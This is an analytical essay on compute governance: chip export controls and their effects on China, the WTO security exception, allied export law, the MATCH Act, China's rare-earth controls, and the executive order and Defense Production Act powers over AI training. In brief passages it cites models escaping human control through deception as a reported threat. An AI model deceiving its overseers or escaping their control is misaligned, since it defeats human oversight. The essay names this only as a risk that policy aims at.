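Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. Nvidia legally shipped more than a million H20s there that year. Both figures come from TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with Fist. The smuggling figure is rough because successful smugglers leave no records.

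As a rough comparison, if every smuggled chip had been an H100, the total would have been about 1.6 billion TPP, compared with 2.4 billion for the H20s. Some of the smuggled chips were probably slower, so Nvidia's legal sales of a chip designed to fit the rules most likely gave China considerably more raw computing power than smuggling did. BIS could also act on legal sales much faster, by changing a number in the rules or sending a letter, whereas catching smugglers takes investigators and the help of other governments. Fist wanted a government team to identify the next bottleneck six months ahead, so that officials could act before companies stockpiled.

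### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, dates the effort to 2014, when Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chip factories, equipment makers and designers. The following year the government made self-sufficiency in chips part of its industrial plans. An industry estimate in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* puts China's planned spending from 2014 to 2030 at well over $150 billion. The controls may well have made the policy more urgent. The same article reports that spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, while total investment in chips fell slightly. In 2023, BIS accepted that Chinese suppliers might fill gaps left by the controls.

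Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the main test of whether the money is producing results. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The first figure is a forecast and the second a plan, and they conflict, since Bloomberg's report implies about 300,000 chips in 2025. But a 910C does about five times as many calculations per second as an H20, so even 200,000 would roughly match the computing power of the million H20s Nvidia shipped in 2024. By 2025 China was substituting its own chips for foreign ones, although The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese firms still could not build the precise machines needed for the most advanced chips.

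Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market, which opponents of the controls often cite, is poor evidence that Chinese chips have become as good as Nvidia's. UnHerd puts the share at 54 percent, down from 95, but it would have fallen even if Nvidia's rivals had made no technical progress, because Nvidia could no longer sell its best products in China. Beijing has also told new data centres to use Chinese chips. The order gives Huawei guaranteed customers and money for research, and it weakens American leverage in the way Scharre predicted. Beijing might have issued the order anyway once Chinese chips were good enough, but the controls gave it a reason to do so earlier.

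### The gap between the models

In December 2023 Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China. Just over a year later, R1 performed far better than financial analysts had thought a Chinese company's model could. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston judged that China's AI industry was still competitive with America's despite the controls.

If the aim was to keep a lead of a couple of years, the controls do not seem to have achieved it, but they may still have slowed China down. Measuring their effect would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them, which nobody can observe. A narrow gap could mean that the controls made little difference, or that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have drawn level or moved ahead. Better algorithms, smuggled chips, legal H800s and H20s, and rented computing power all helped Chinese developers over the same period,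 and nobody has separated their effects.

The claim that controls sped up Chinese chipmaking has the same problem. Chinese production grew after 2022, but it was already growing, and the state had been paying for it since 2014. Showing that the controls caused the increase would require a credible estimate of what Huawei and its suppliers would have built if Nvidia's best chips had stayed on sale there. Scharre's alternative is even harder to test, because nobody can know how much leverage the United States would have had in 2026 if it had waited.

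A comparison over time might have helped if the policy had stayed the same for several years, but BIS rewrote the limits after one year and restricted the H20 in 2025. The Trump administration then relaxed controls on stronger chips, including the H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says the changes disrupt allies' industrial planning. These changes also weaken the case for waiting, which depends on a government being able to maintain a threat for years and then carry it out.

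## Trade treaties and allied law: the WTO complaint and the Dutch licences

BIS faced little legal risk in American courts when it wrote the October 2022 rule, but the United States had also promised China, by treaty, not to restrict exports. Without such a promise, a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1986, in a case about an American embargo on Nicaragua, but found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty between the two countries. In 1940 the obstacle to export controls was a commercial treaty with Japan, which the United States ended on six months' notice. Today the obstacle is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China since 2001. A country can also leave the WTO on six months' notice, but it would lose its treaty rights against every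 other member.

### The general ban and the security exception

Article XI of the GATT bars a member from restricting exports to another member except through duties, taxes or other charges. The ban covers limits "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures", which seems to describe a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. Members may temporarily restrict exports to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods. This exception would have covered the official reason for the American controls of 1940, to keep scarce materials at home. Article I also requires a member to treat all other members alike.

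The WTO has enforced the ban on export limits. In 2014 it ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, which China had defended as conservation, and China dropped them the next year. But Article XXI, the security exception, overrides the rest of the agreement. It has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
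- Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three situations. The action must relate to fissionable materials, relate to military supply, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Military supply means trade in arms, and trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
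- Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace.

A government can therefore restrict trade in uranium or military supplies even without an emergency. For most other goods it needs a war or an emergency, and the United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether there is one. Lawyers call this reading of the exception "self-judging".

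### Russia, Ukraine and the meaning of an emergency

No WTO panel ruled on the exception until 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Relations between the two countries had collapsed in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. From January 2016 Russia made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan detour through Belarus, and that July it banned many goods from crossing Russia at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia offered little defence beyond saying that it considered the measures necessary in an emergency and that a panel had no power to look further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel could not review the matter.

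In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected that argument. A member may judge whether an action is necessary and, in general, what its essential security interests are, but the panel decides as a matter of fact whether an emergency exists and whether the member acted during it. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to military or public order interests.

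The panellists also required good faith, which they tested in two ways. A member must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and it must give more detail the less the emergency resembles war. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests, which is easy to establish because the member does not have to show that a milder measure would have failed.

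Russia won, although it had described its emergency only as a hypothetical question about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panellists accepted this as "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

The negotiating records of 1947 support the panel, and they also help governments that act before a war. When the Dutch delegate asked what an emergency was, the American delegate cited the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it kept exports under "rigid control". Roosevelt's licensing system of 1940 and 1941 was therefore close to the original example. But the American delegation had also argued privately over whether each country should be the sole judge of its own case. One delegate said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to include such an escape, and the delegation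 voted in favour of outside review.

### The metals tariffs and the missing appeal court

CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts that the United States lost four cases in December 2022 over its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had defended under the same exception. Washington had argued that worldwide overcapacity in metals threatened an industry the armed forces needed. The panels did not consider this grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The Biden administration rejected the rulings, repeated that the WTO could not review national security decisions, and appealed.

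The appeals blocked the rulings because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. The United States refuses to approve new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the American grievances, among them that the body missed its deadlines and treated past decisions as binding. A panel report under appeal has no legal force, so a losing government can appeal and carry on as before. The United States did this again in February 2026, when it appealed a report on American tax credits in a case brought by China, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

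### China's complaint about the chip controls

China filed DS615, its complaint against the chip controls, on December 12, 2022, three days after the metals rulings. It relied on Articles I and XI, and on WTO rules about services, investment, patents and the publication of trade regulations. An American trade spokesman answered that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

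*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the fullest analysis and calls the dispute "a surprisingly close call". Jaffe is unsure whether the controls even breach Articles I and XI, partly because governments have avoided the question for almost eighty years. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing, and the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without settling the law. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese licences for chipmaking chemicals, but dropped the case in 2023 when relations improved. A breach of Article XI nevertheless looks likely from its wording, and Article I is also a problem because BIS presumes denial for China and approval for some other countries. The outcome would then depend on the security exception.

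The clause on fissionable materials does little to justify the controls. BIS cited China's nuclear weapons research, but a chip is neither a fissionable material nor a raw material for one.

The clause on military supply is more promising, and it does not require an emergency. The United States could argue that, under military-civil fusion, a sale to a civilian company supplies the Chinese army "indirectly". Yicai Global's *Is the US Chip Export Ban Consistent With Its WTO Commitments?* objects that chips are a general-purpose technology, and notes that the Pentagon accounts for only 1 percent of the American chip industry's revenue. That figure measures American military demand, not Chinese, but the objection has some force. The 2019 panel noted that in an earlier case "relating to" had meant a close and genuine link between means and ends. A ban on sales to a Chinese military university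 would easily pass that test, but a rule that covers every company, school and online shop in China might not.

Kim (2025) reads the panels' decisions as confining the remaining exception, the emergency clause, to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations, which would rule out the chip controls. But the 2019 definition of an emergency also included latent conflict and heightened tension, and the danger of war over Taiwan could fit. The United States would have to explain in some detail why this counts as an emergency, since it still trades with China and its President still meets Xi Jinping.

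Statements by the American government also give China evidence that the controls serve trade interests. China's complaint quotes ECRA's statement of policy on keeping American leadership in science and manufacturing. China could add Sullivan's aim of as large a lead as possible and Raimondo's promise not to let China catch up. The 2019 panel said that a member acts in bad faith if it relabels its trade interests as security interests. The United States could reply that a technical lead has military value, but its later decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds makes that reply less convincing.

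The United States would probably succeed in defending its controls on military buyers but struggle to defend the rest, though no ruling is near. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, and Jaffe wrote in April 2026 that it had not gone to a panel. Since filing, China has only expanded its complaint, most recently in January 2025. It could have asked for a panel within months of filing, but the United States could have appealed any defeat to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals. A narrow reading of the security exception would also have endangered China's own export controls. In the Russian case, China had argued that members have wide discretion to define their essential security interests.

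### What European and Japanese law allows

The WTO has therefore put little practical restraint on the chip controls, and America's allies face tighter limits in their own law. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and the leading maker of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, which the EU copies into its own, so the Dutch government needed no new law to stop a sale. In 2019, under American pressure, the government blocked ASML's first EUV delivery to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

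The DUV machines that China bought instead were not on the list. The Netherlands could still control them through Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which lets a member state ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the European Commission, which publishes the measure. Article 10 then lets other member states require licences for the same item if they tell the exporter that its use might threaten public security. One member state can therefore act without waiting for Wassenaar or the rest of the EU.

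The Dutch announced the licence requirement in March 2023, and it took effect on September 1. It covered immersion DUV machines, which project light through water, if they could align successive layers of a chip to within 1.5 nanometres. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders, but the six months' warning did not discourage buyers. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML models because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch put those models under their own licences, which returned the decisions to the Dutch government.

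European officials must make a narrower finding than ECRA requires. The European Court of Justice held in 1995, in a case about an industrial furnace bound for Libya, that "public security" includes a country's external security. But a restriction must be proportionate, and a court can review whether it is. The Dutch government gave three reasons for its chip policy: preventing military use, avoiding dependence on other countries and keeping its technological lead. Only the first clearly falls within public security.

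Japan's statute was once even narrower. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that the government had unlawfully refused export licences for goods on the CoCom list, because the law then allowed refusals only on economic grounds. After the Toshiba affair, parliament added the maintenance of international peace and security as a ground, and Japan used that power in 2023 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

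| | Purpose the law allows | Reach over goods made abroad | Review of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (ECRA) | Limiting another country's military potential; preserving US military superiority; other listed aims | Wide, if made with American technology or parts | Almost none in court |
| Netherlands (EU regulation) | Public security or human rights | Little; mainly exports from the EU | National courts and the European Court of Justice |
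| Japan (foreign exchange and trade law) | International peace and security | Little; mainly exports from Japan | Ordinary courts |
| China (export control law of 2020) | "National security and interests" | Claimed, if they contain Chinese material or used Chinese technology | Appeal within the administration, with a final decision |

The EU regulation also leaves a gap in servicing, because it requires a licence for technical help with listed goods only if officials warn that the goods may serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. BIS stretched its own weapons clause to cover Americans working in Chinese chip factories. European officials would find it hard to do the same, although they can refuse licences for controlled spare parts and software.

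### The MATCH Act

To close these gaps, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in both chambers on April 2, 2026. It would ban exports of certain "chokepoint" machines, including immersion DUV systems, to anywhere in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment has since dropped cryogenic etching tools from the ban. The bill would also cut off all facilities run by five Chinese chip companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors describe this as a way to make controls uniform.

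The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American agencies 150 days from enactment to close the gaps in their own controls. Allies would have the same period to adopt matching controls, and *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the US government could extend it by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines from allied countries. The rule would cover repairs and software updates as well as sales, with a policy of denying licences.

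An ally could therefore have up to 240 days, and Chinese buyers, who have already started stocking up, would have the same time to buy more. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. More than 300 ASML machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and without ASML's maintenance their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. A servicing ban would resemble the oil embargo on Japan more closely than a chip ban does, because it would gradually reduce the chipmaking capacity China already has. It would also give Beijing a deadline for retaliating or learning to repair the machines. Critics of the bill expect Chinese engineers to take some apart and copy them.

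ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and that the bill would speed up Chinese competition. ASML has an obvious interest in making these claims. It could also face penalties from both sides, because China adopted decrees in 2026 that punish foreign firms for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

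The Dutch government's objection to the MATCH Act is mainly about who decides on licences. It prefers to judge them case by case and calls the bill's reach abroad "unacceptable". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on November 25 that he was working to stop the bill from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Bakolia in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. Britain and France responded in much the same way to American pipeline controls in the 1980s. The bill had not passed by the end of November, but a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expected Congress to include it in the annual defence bill.

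### China's controls on rare earths

China has adopted the same methods for materials it dominates. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets. In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to ship a product between two other countries if the product contained more than 0.1 percent Chinese material or used Chinese processing technology. American rules on foreign goods with American parts usually apply once those parts make up 25 percent of the goods' value, although the foreign direct product rule has no minimum.

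China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended that suspension by two months, along with a separate suspension of older restrictions aimed at the United States.

| Announced | Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
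| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some battery materials and processing technology; reach abroad | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The dates come from Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told Voice of America that the second extension roughly matched the expiry of the tariff truce.

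The ban on sales to American military users fits the GATT's clause on military supply well. The October rules would be harder to defend, because China suspended them as part of a trade deal. The United States has the same difficulty. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), it reportedly agreed in return to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. If either government had to defend its controls before a WTO panel, the other could point out that those controls had been negotiated along with tariffs.

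## The 2023 executive order on large training runs

Export rules and trade treaties apply to things that cross a border. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first federal measure aimed at training itself. The Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects from civil rights to banking in 36 pages, about three of which deal with training. The order required developers of the largest models to report their activities to the government, but it did not require them to get permission or limit the size of a training run.

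Biden issued the order before any AI disaster had happened and without a statute written for the purpose. He relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for American developers and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (a model's numerical weights) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

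Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The last column of the table converts each threshold into Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed during training.

| What had to be reported | Threshold | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | 30,000 chips for 98 days |
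| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | 100 chips for 29 days |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second at full speed, in one data centre with links above 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 chips, counting 16-bit operations |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and many universities could have reached it. The order didn't make clear whether a biological model above that threshold had to be reported if it had fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

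The cluster reports gave officials a way to look for undeclared training runs, but the reporting threshold was too high for this to work well. A cluster of 30,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the threshold, yet it could train a reportable model in just over three months. An owner could also stay under the threshold by dividing the machines between two data centres.

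Developers had to report planned training as well as training under way, so officials could learn of a run before it started. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, developers had to report test results only if they had run tests involving biological weapons, software exploits, influencing events or self-replication.

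The order gave officials no power to delay a training run, even if a report alarmed them. It did ask the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training and release of models that might help someone make such weapons, which suggests that the White House saw reporting as a first step.

### Does the survey power cover AI?

The order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that it relied mainly on section 705, which lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can also make companies keep records and inspect their premises. The information must help the government administer the Act or study how well American industry could support the national defence.

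BIS normally uses section 705 for one-off surveys of a single industry, and the institute says it last surveyed AI in 1994. The order required reports on an "ongoing basis". The institute calls this unusual, and notes that President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using the power to gather industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". But it rejects two common objections: that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. Both objections look weak, because a duty to report does not restrict production and section 705 does not require an emergency.

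Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, makes a more careful case against the order. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad, but argues that surveys must serve the Act's purpose of keeping critical goods available for defence, and that AI was not scarce. Mehra adds that past Presidents had used the Act for concrete problems, such as shortages of metals or vaccines, while Biden was collecting information about harms that might never occur, mainly to help write future regulations. Mehra also thinks a court might apply the major questions doctrine, because the cost to companies could be large.

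The point about purpose is the strongest of these. A permanent duty to report safety tests looks more like supervision than a study of industry. But Mehra takes many of the order's aims from its general statement of principles, which mentions bias and the labelling of AI content. The reporting section dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and stolen model weights. The DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based". The government has also long used the Act to prepare for events that may not happen. Mehra's own history of the Act includes President Eisenhower's use of it to stockpile minerals.

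Mehra would let a President require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses, provided the order identified a specific foreign threat and a clear link to defence. That is a large concession, because the government could then collect much of the same information under a better-drafted order. Section 705 probably supported the reports on security and weapons-related tests, though the open-ended duration was a weakness. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

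### From private requests to revocation

The Commerce Department said on social media that it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024, but it had published no rule explaining them when the institute wrote its survey. In September 2024 BIS proposed a system under which companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, including any they planned within the next six months. BIS proposed to add this duty to its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which partly answered the objection about purpose.

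BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order. Trump could remove the reporting requirement without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order.

Concern about cyberattacks continued after the order ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later Trump order, Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to assess how advanced models might be used in offensive and defensive cyber operations and to work with private companies on AI security.

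### Why priority is different from prohibition

Title I of the DPA is much more forceful than the survey power, but it mainly helps the government get things made. An official can rate a contract DO or DX. The company must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary work. It can use any remaining capacity as it likes. The government has to buy something to use this power, and other customers are delayed only as a side effect.

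To stop a training run this way, the government would have to buy almost all the computing time available to the developer. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, renting 100,000 chips for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, and the developer could still look for chips elsewhere. A court might also ask how the government was using so much computing power.

The power to allocate materials, services and facilities comes closer to a power to forbid, because a factory denied a material it needs has to stop. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. The statute lets the President allocate "upon such conditions" as he or she considers necessary for national defence. James Baker, formerly chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has described this as the kind of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak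 into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes the remark and notes that the power has barely been used since the Korean War. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of these broader powers, but the Institute for Law & AI does not.

An allocation order against an AI developer would also have to serve the Defense Production Act's purpose of promoting the national defence. The President could probably show that advanced chips are scarce and critical, but scarce materials are usually rationed because defence users need more of them. An order sending a developer's chips to military laboratories would therefore look conventional. If the chips were instead left idle because the President thought the planned model too dangerous, the government would have to persuade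 a court that preventing production can also promote the national defence.

### The threat against Anthropic

The next dispute over the DPA and AI concerned the government's attempt to secure broader use of a company's models. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He threatened to use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

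Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, and distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make. One was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms, and could rely on the broad wording about conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein found neither argument conclusive but thought the wording on allocation slightly favoured the government.

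The Pentagon might instead want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily make. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI had relied on a general law about court orders, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger statute. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects.

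Biden's order slightly weakened Anthropic's position because it set a precedent for applying the Defense Production Act to AI. Republicans had called the order's reporting duties overreach, but Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive. If a broad reading of the Act's words "upon such conditions" let one President remove a developer's safety limits, another could use the same reading to impose limits as a condition of getting chips.

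The threat also put pressure on companies without a court ruling. Disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company that received one to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which the judge can do within days. A company that wants to avoid this process may settle first.

### Was the Act renewed?

Congress extended the DPA beyond September 2026, but only until December 11, in a stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). On October 22, Trump used the Act to make federal money available for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but was due to expire within days.

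The House bill to modernise the Act would extend it to September 2031 and require priority orders to respond to a declared emergency or disaster. That requirement might limit the government less than it seems to, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time and a President can declare another. But the government would still have to connect its order to one of them, which Hegseth did not have to do in February.

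According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a few provisions of the DPA never expire, including section 708 on voluntary agreements. Companies can make these agreements to support national defence, with the President's approval, and use them as a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use section 708 to agree to pause or to set how fast training runs grow in size. The survey power in section 705 lapses with the rest of the Act, so during a lapse a President could approve a voluntary slowdown but could not use that power to make companies report whether they were keeping to it.

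### Foreign customers and American clouds

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can rent one in an American data centre. Biden's order used IEEPA to try to make such rentals visible to the government. It relied on an existing national emergency, which President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and Trump had extended to cloud services on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office.

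On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers whose transactions could result in training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Biden's order required similar checks by foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and the IP addresses used to reach the account. An American company could not supply a reseller that refused to report large training runs.

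The order's temporary test for foreign customers' training runs was narrower than its test for American developers. It covered a model only if the customer trained it with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A customer that rented 30,000 H100s for 98 days would have met the first condition but not the second. Commerce could change the test, so the order did not legally limit coverage to the few customers the temporary test would have caught.

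The proposal was less controversial than requiring reports from American developers, partly because it fits well within IEEPA. The statute lets the President "investigate" and "regulate" transactions in which a foreign national has an interest, and renting computers to a foreign customer is clearly such a transaction. The rule would not have covered an American who rented the same computers for the same run.

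BIS had not issued a final version when Biden left office. Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left in place the cyber emergency and his own 2021 order on verifying cloud customers. A later President could therefore revive most of the proposal without declaring a new emergency, as long as presidents keep renewing the existing one.

### What *Learning Resources v. Trump* decided

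Less than two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, he began using IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits, and imposed duties, including one of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the statute did not allow the tariffs.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the text of IEEPA, which lists nine verbs for what the President may do with foreign transactions, including "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit". The list does not include tariffs or duties. The government relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the Court found that this word does not normally include a power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that the agency cannot tax it. IEEPA also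 applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

The government also argued that if a President can ban imports, he must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that taxing is a different kind of power, because it raises money from Americans, and the Constitution gives that power to Congress. He added that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century.

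Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applies the major questions doctrine. The three rejected any exception for emergency laws because "emergency powers" tend to "kindle emergencies", quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the steel case. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and said the doctrine was unnecessary. Rozenshtein overstates the doctrine's role in saying the Court used it to strike down the tariffs, because the part of the opinion applying it had no majority.

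### What the ruling means for a limit on compute

A President could still use IEEPA to ban large training runs by foreign customers on American clouds, or to require licences for them. The statute expressly mentions licences, and its power to "prohibit" foreign transactions covers a ban. The majority cited as typical uses earlier orders that blocked diamonds from Sierra Leone and dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. A ban on renting chips to particular foreign companies would be much like those orders.

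The President could not tax computing power, because the tax would fail for the same reason as the tariffs. A tax per 10^24 operations might be a sensible way to discourage very large runs, and it would be less severe than a ban, but the ruling leaves the President with the harsher tools.

A limit on domestic training runs would be much harder to defend, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property and a substantially foreign threat. The government might point to an AI company's foreign shareholders, customers or lenders. The wording "any interest" is broad and could well support an order blocking a foreign investor's money. But extending it to everything the company does with its own computers would give the President control of almost any large American business, since most have some foreign shareholders. Congress deliberately left purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA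 in 1977.

Whether a threat counts as foreign also depends on the kind of danger. A plan by foreign spies to steal a model's weights is a foreign threat, while a model that might escape its American developer's control is mostly a domestic one, even if it would affect other countries.

The justices' views on the major questions doctrine make the outcome less certain but do not remove this problem. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably require clear permission from Congress before a President could halt a leading industry's work. They said the doctrine applied especially strongly to tariffs because taxing is a core power of Congress, so they might be more lenient about a safety measure. The three dissenters, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, were more willing to defer to the President. But Kavanaugh's dissent, which the other two joined, relied partly on a foreign affairs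 exception that would not easily cover a training run in Texas.

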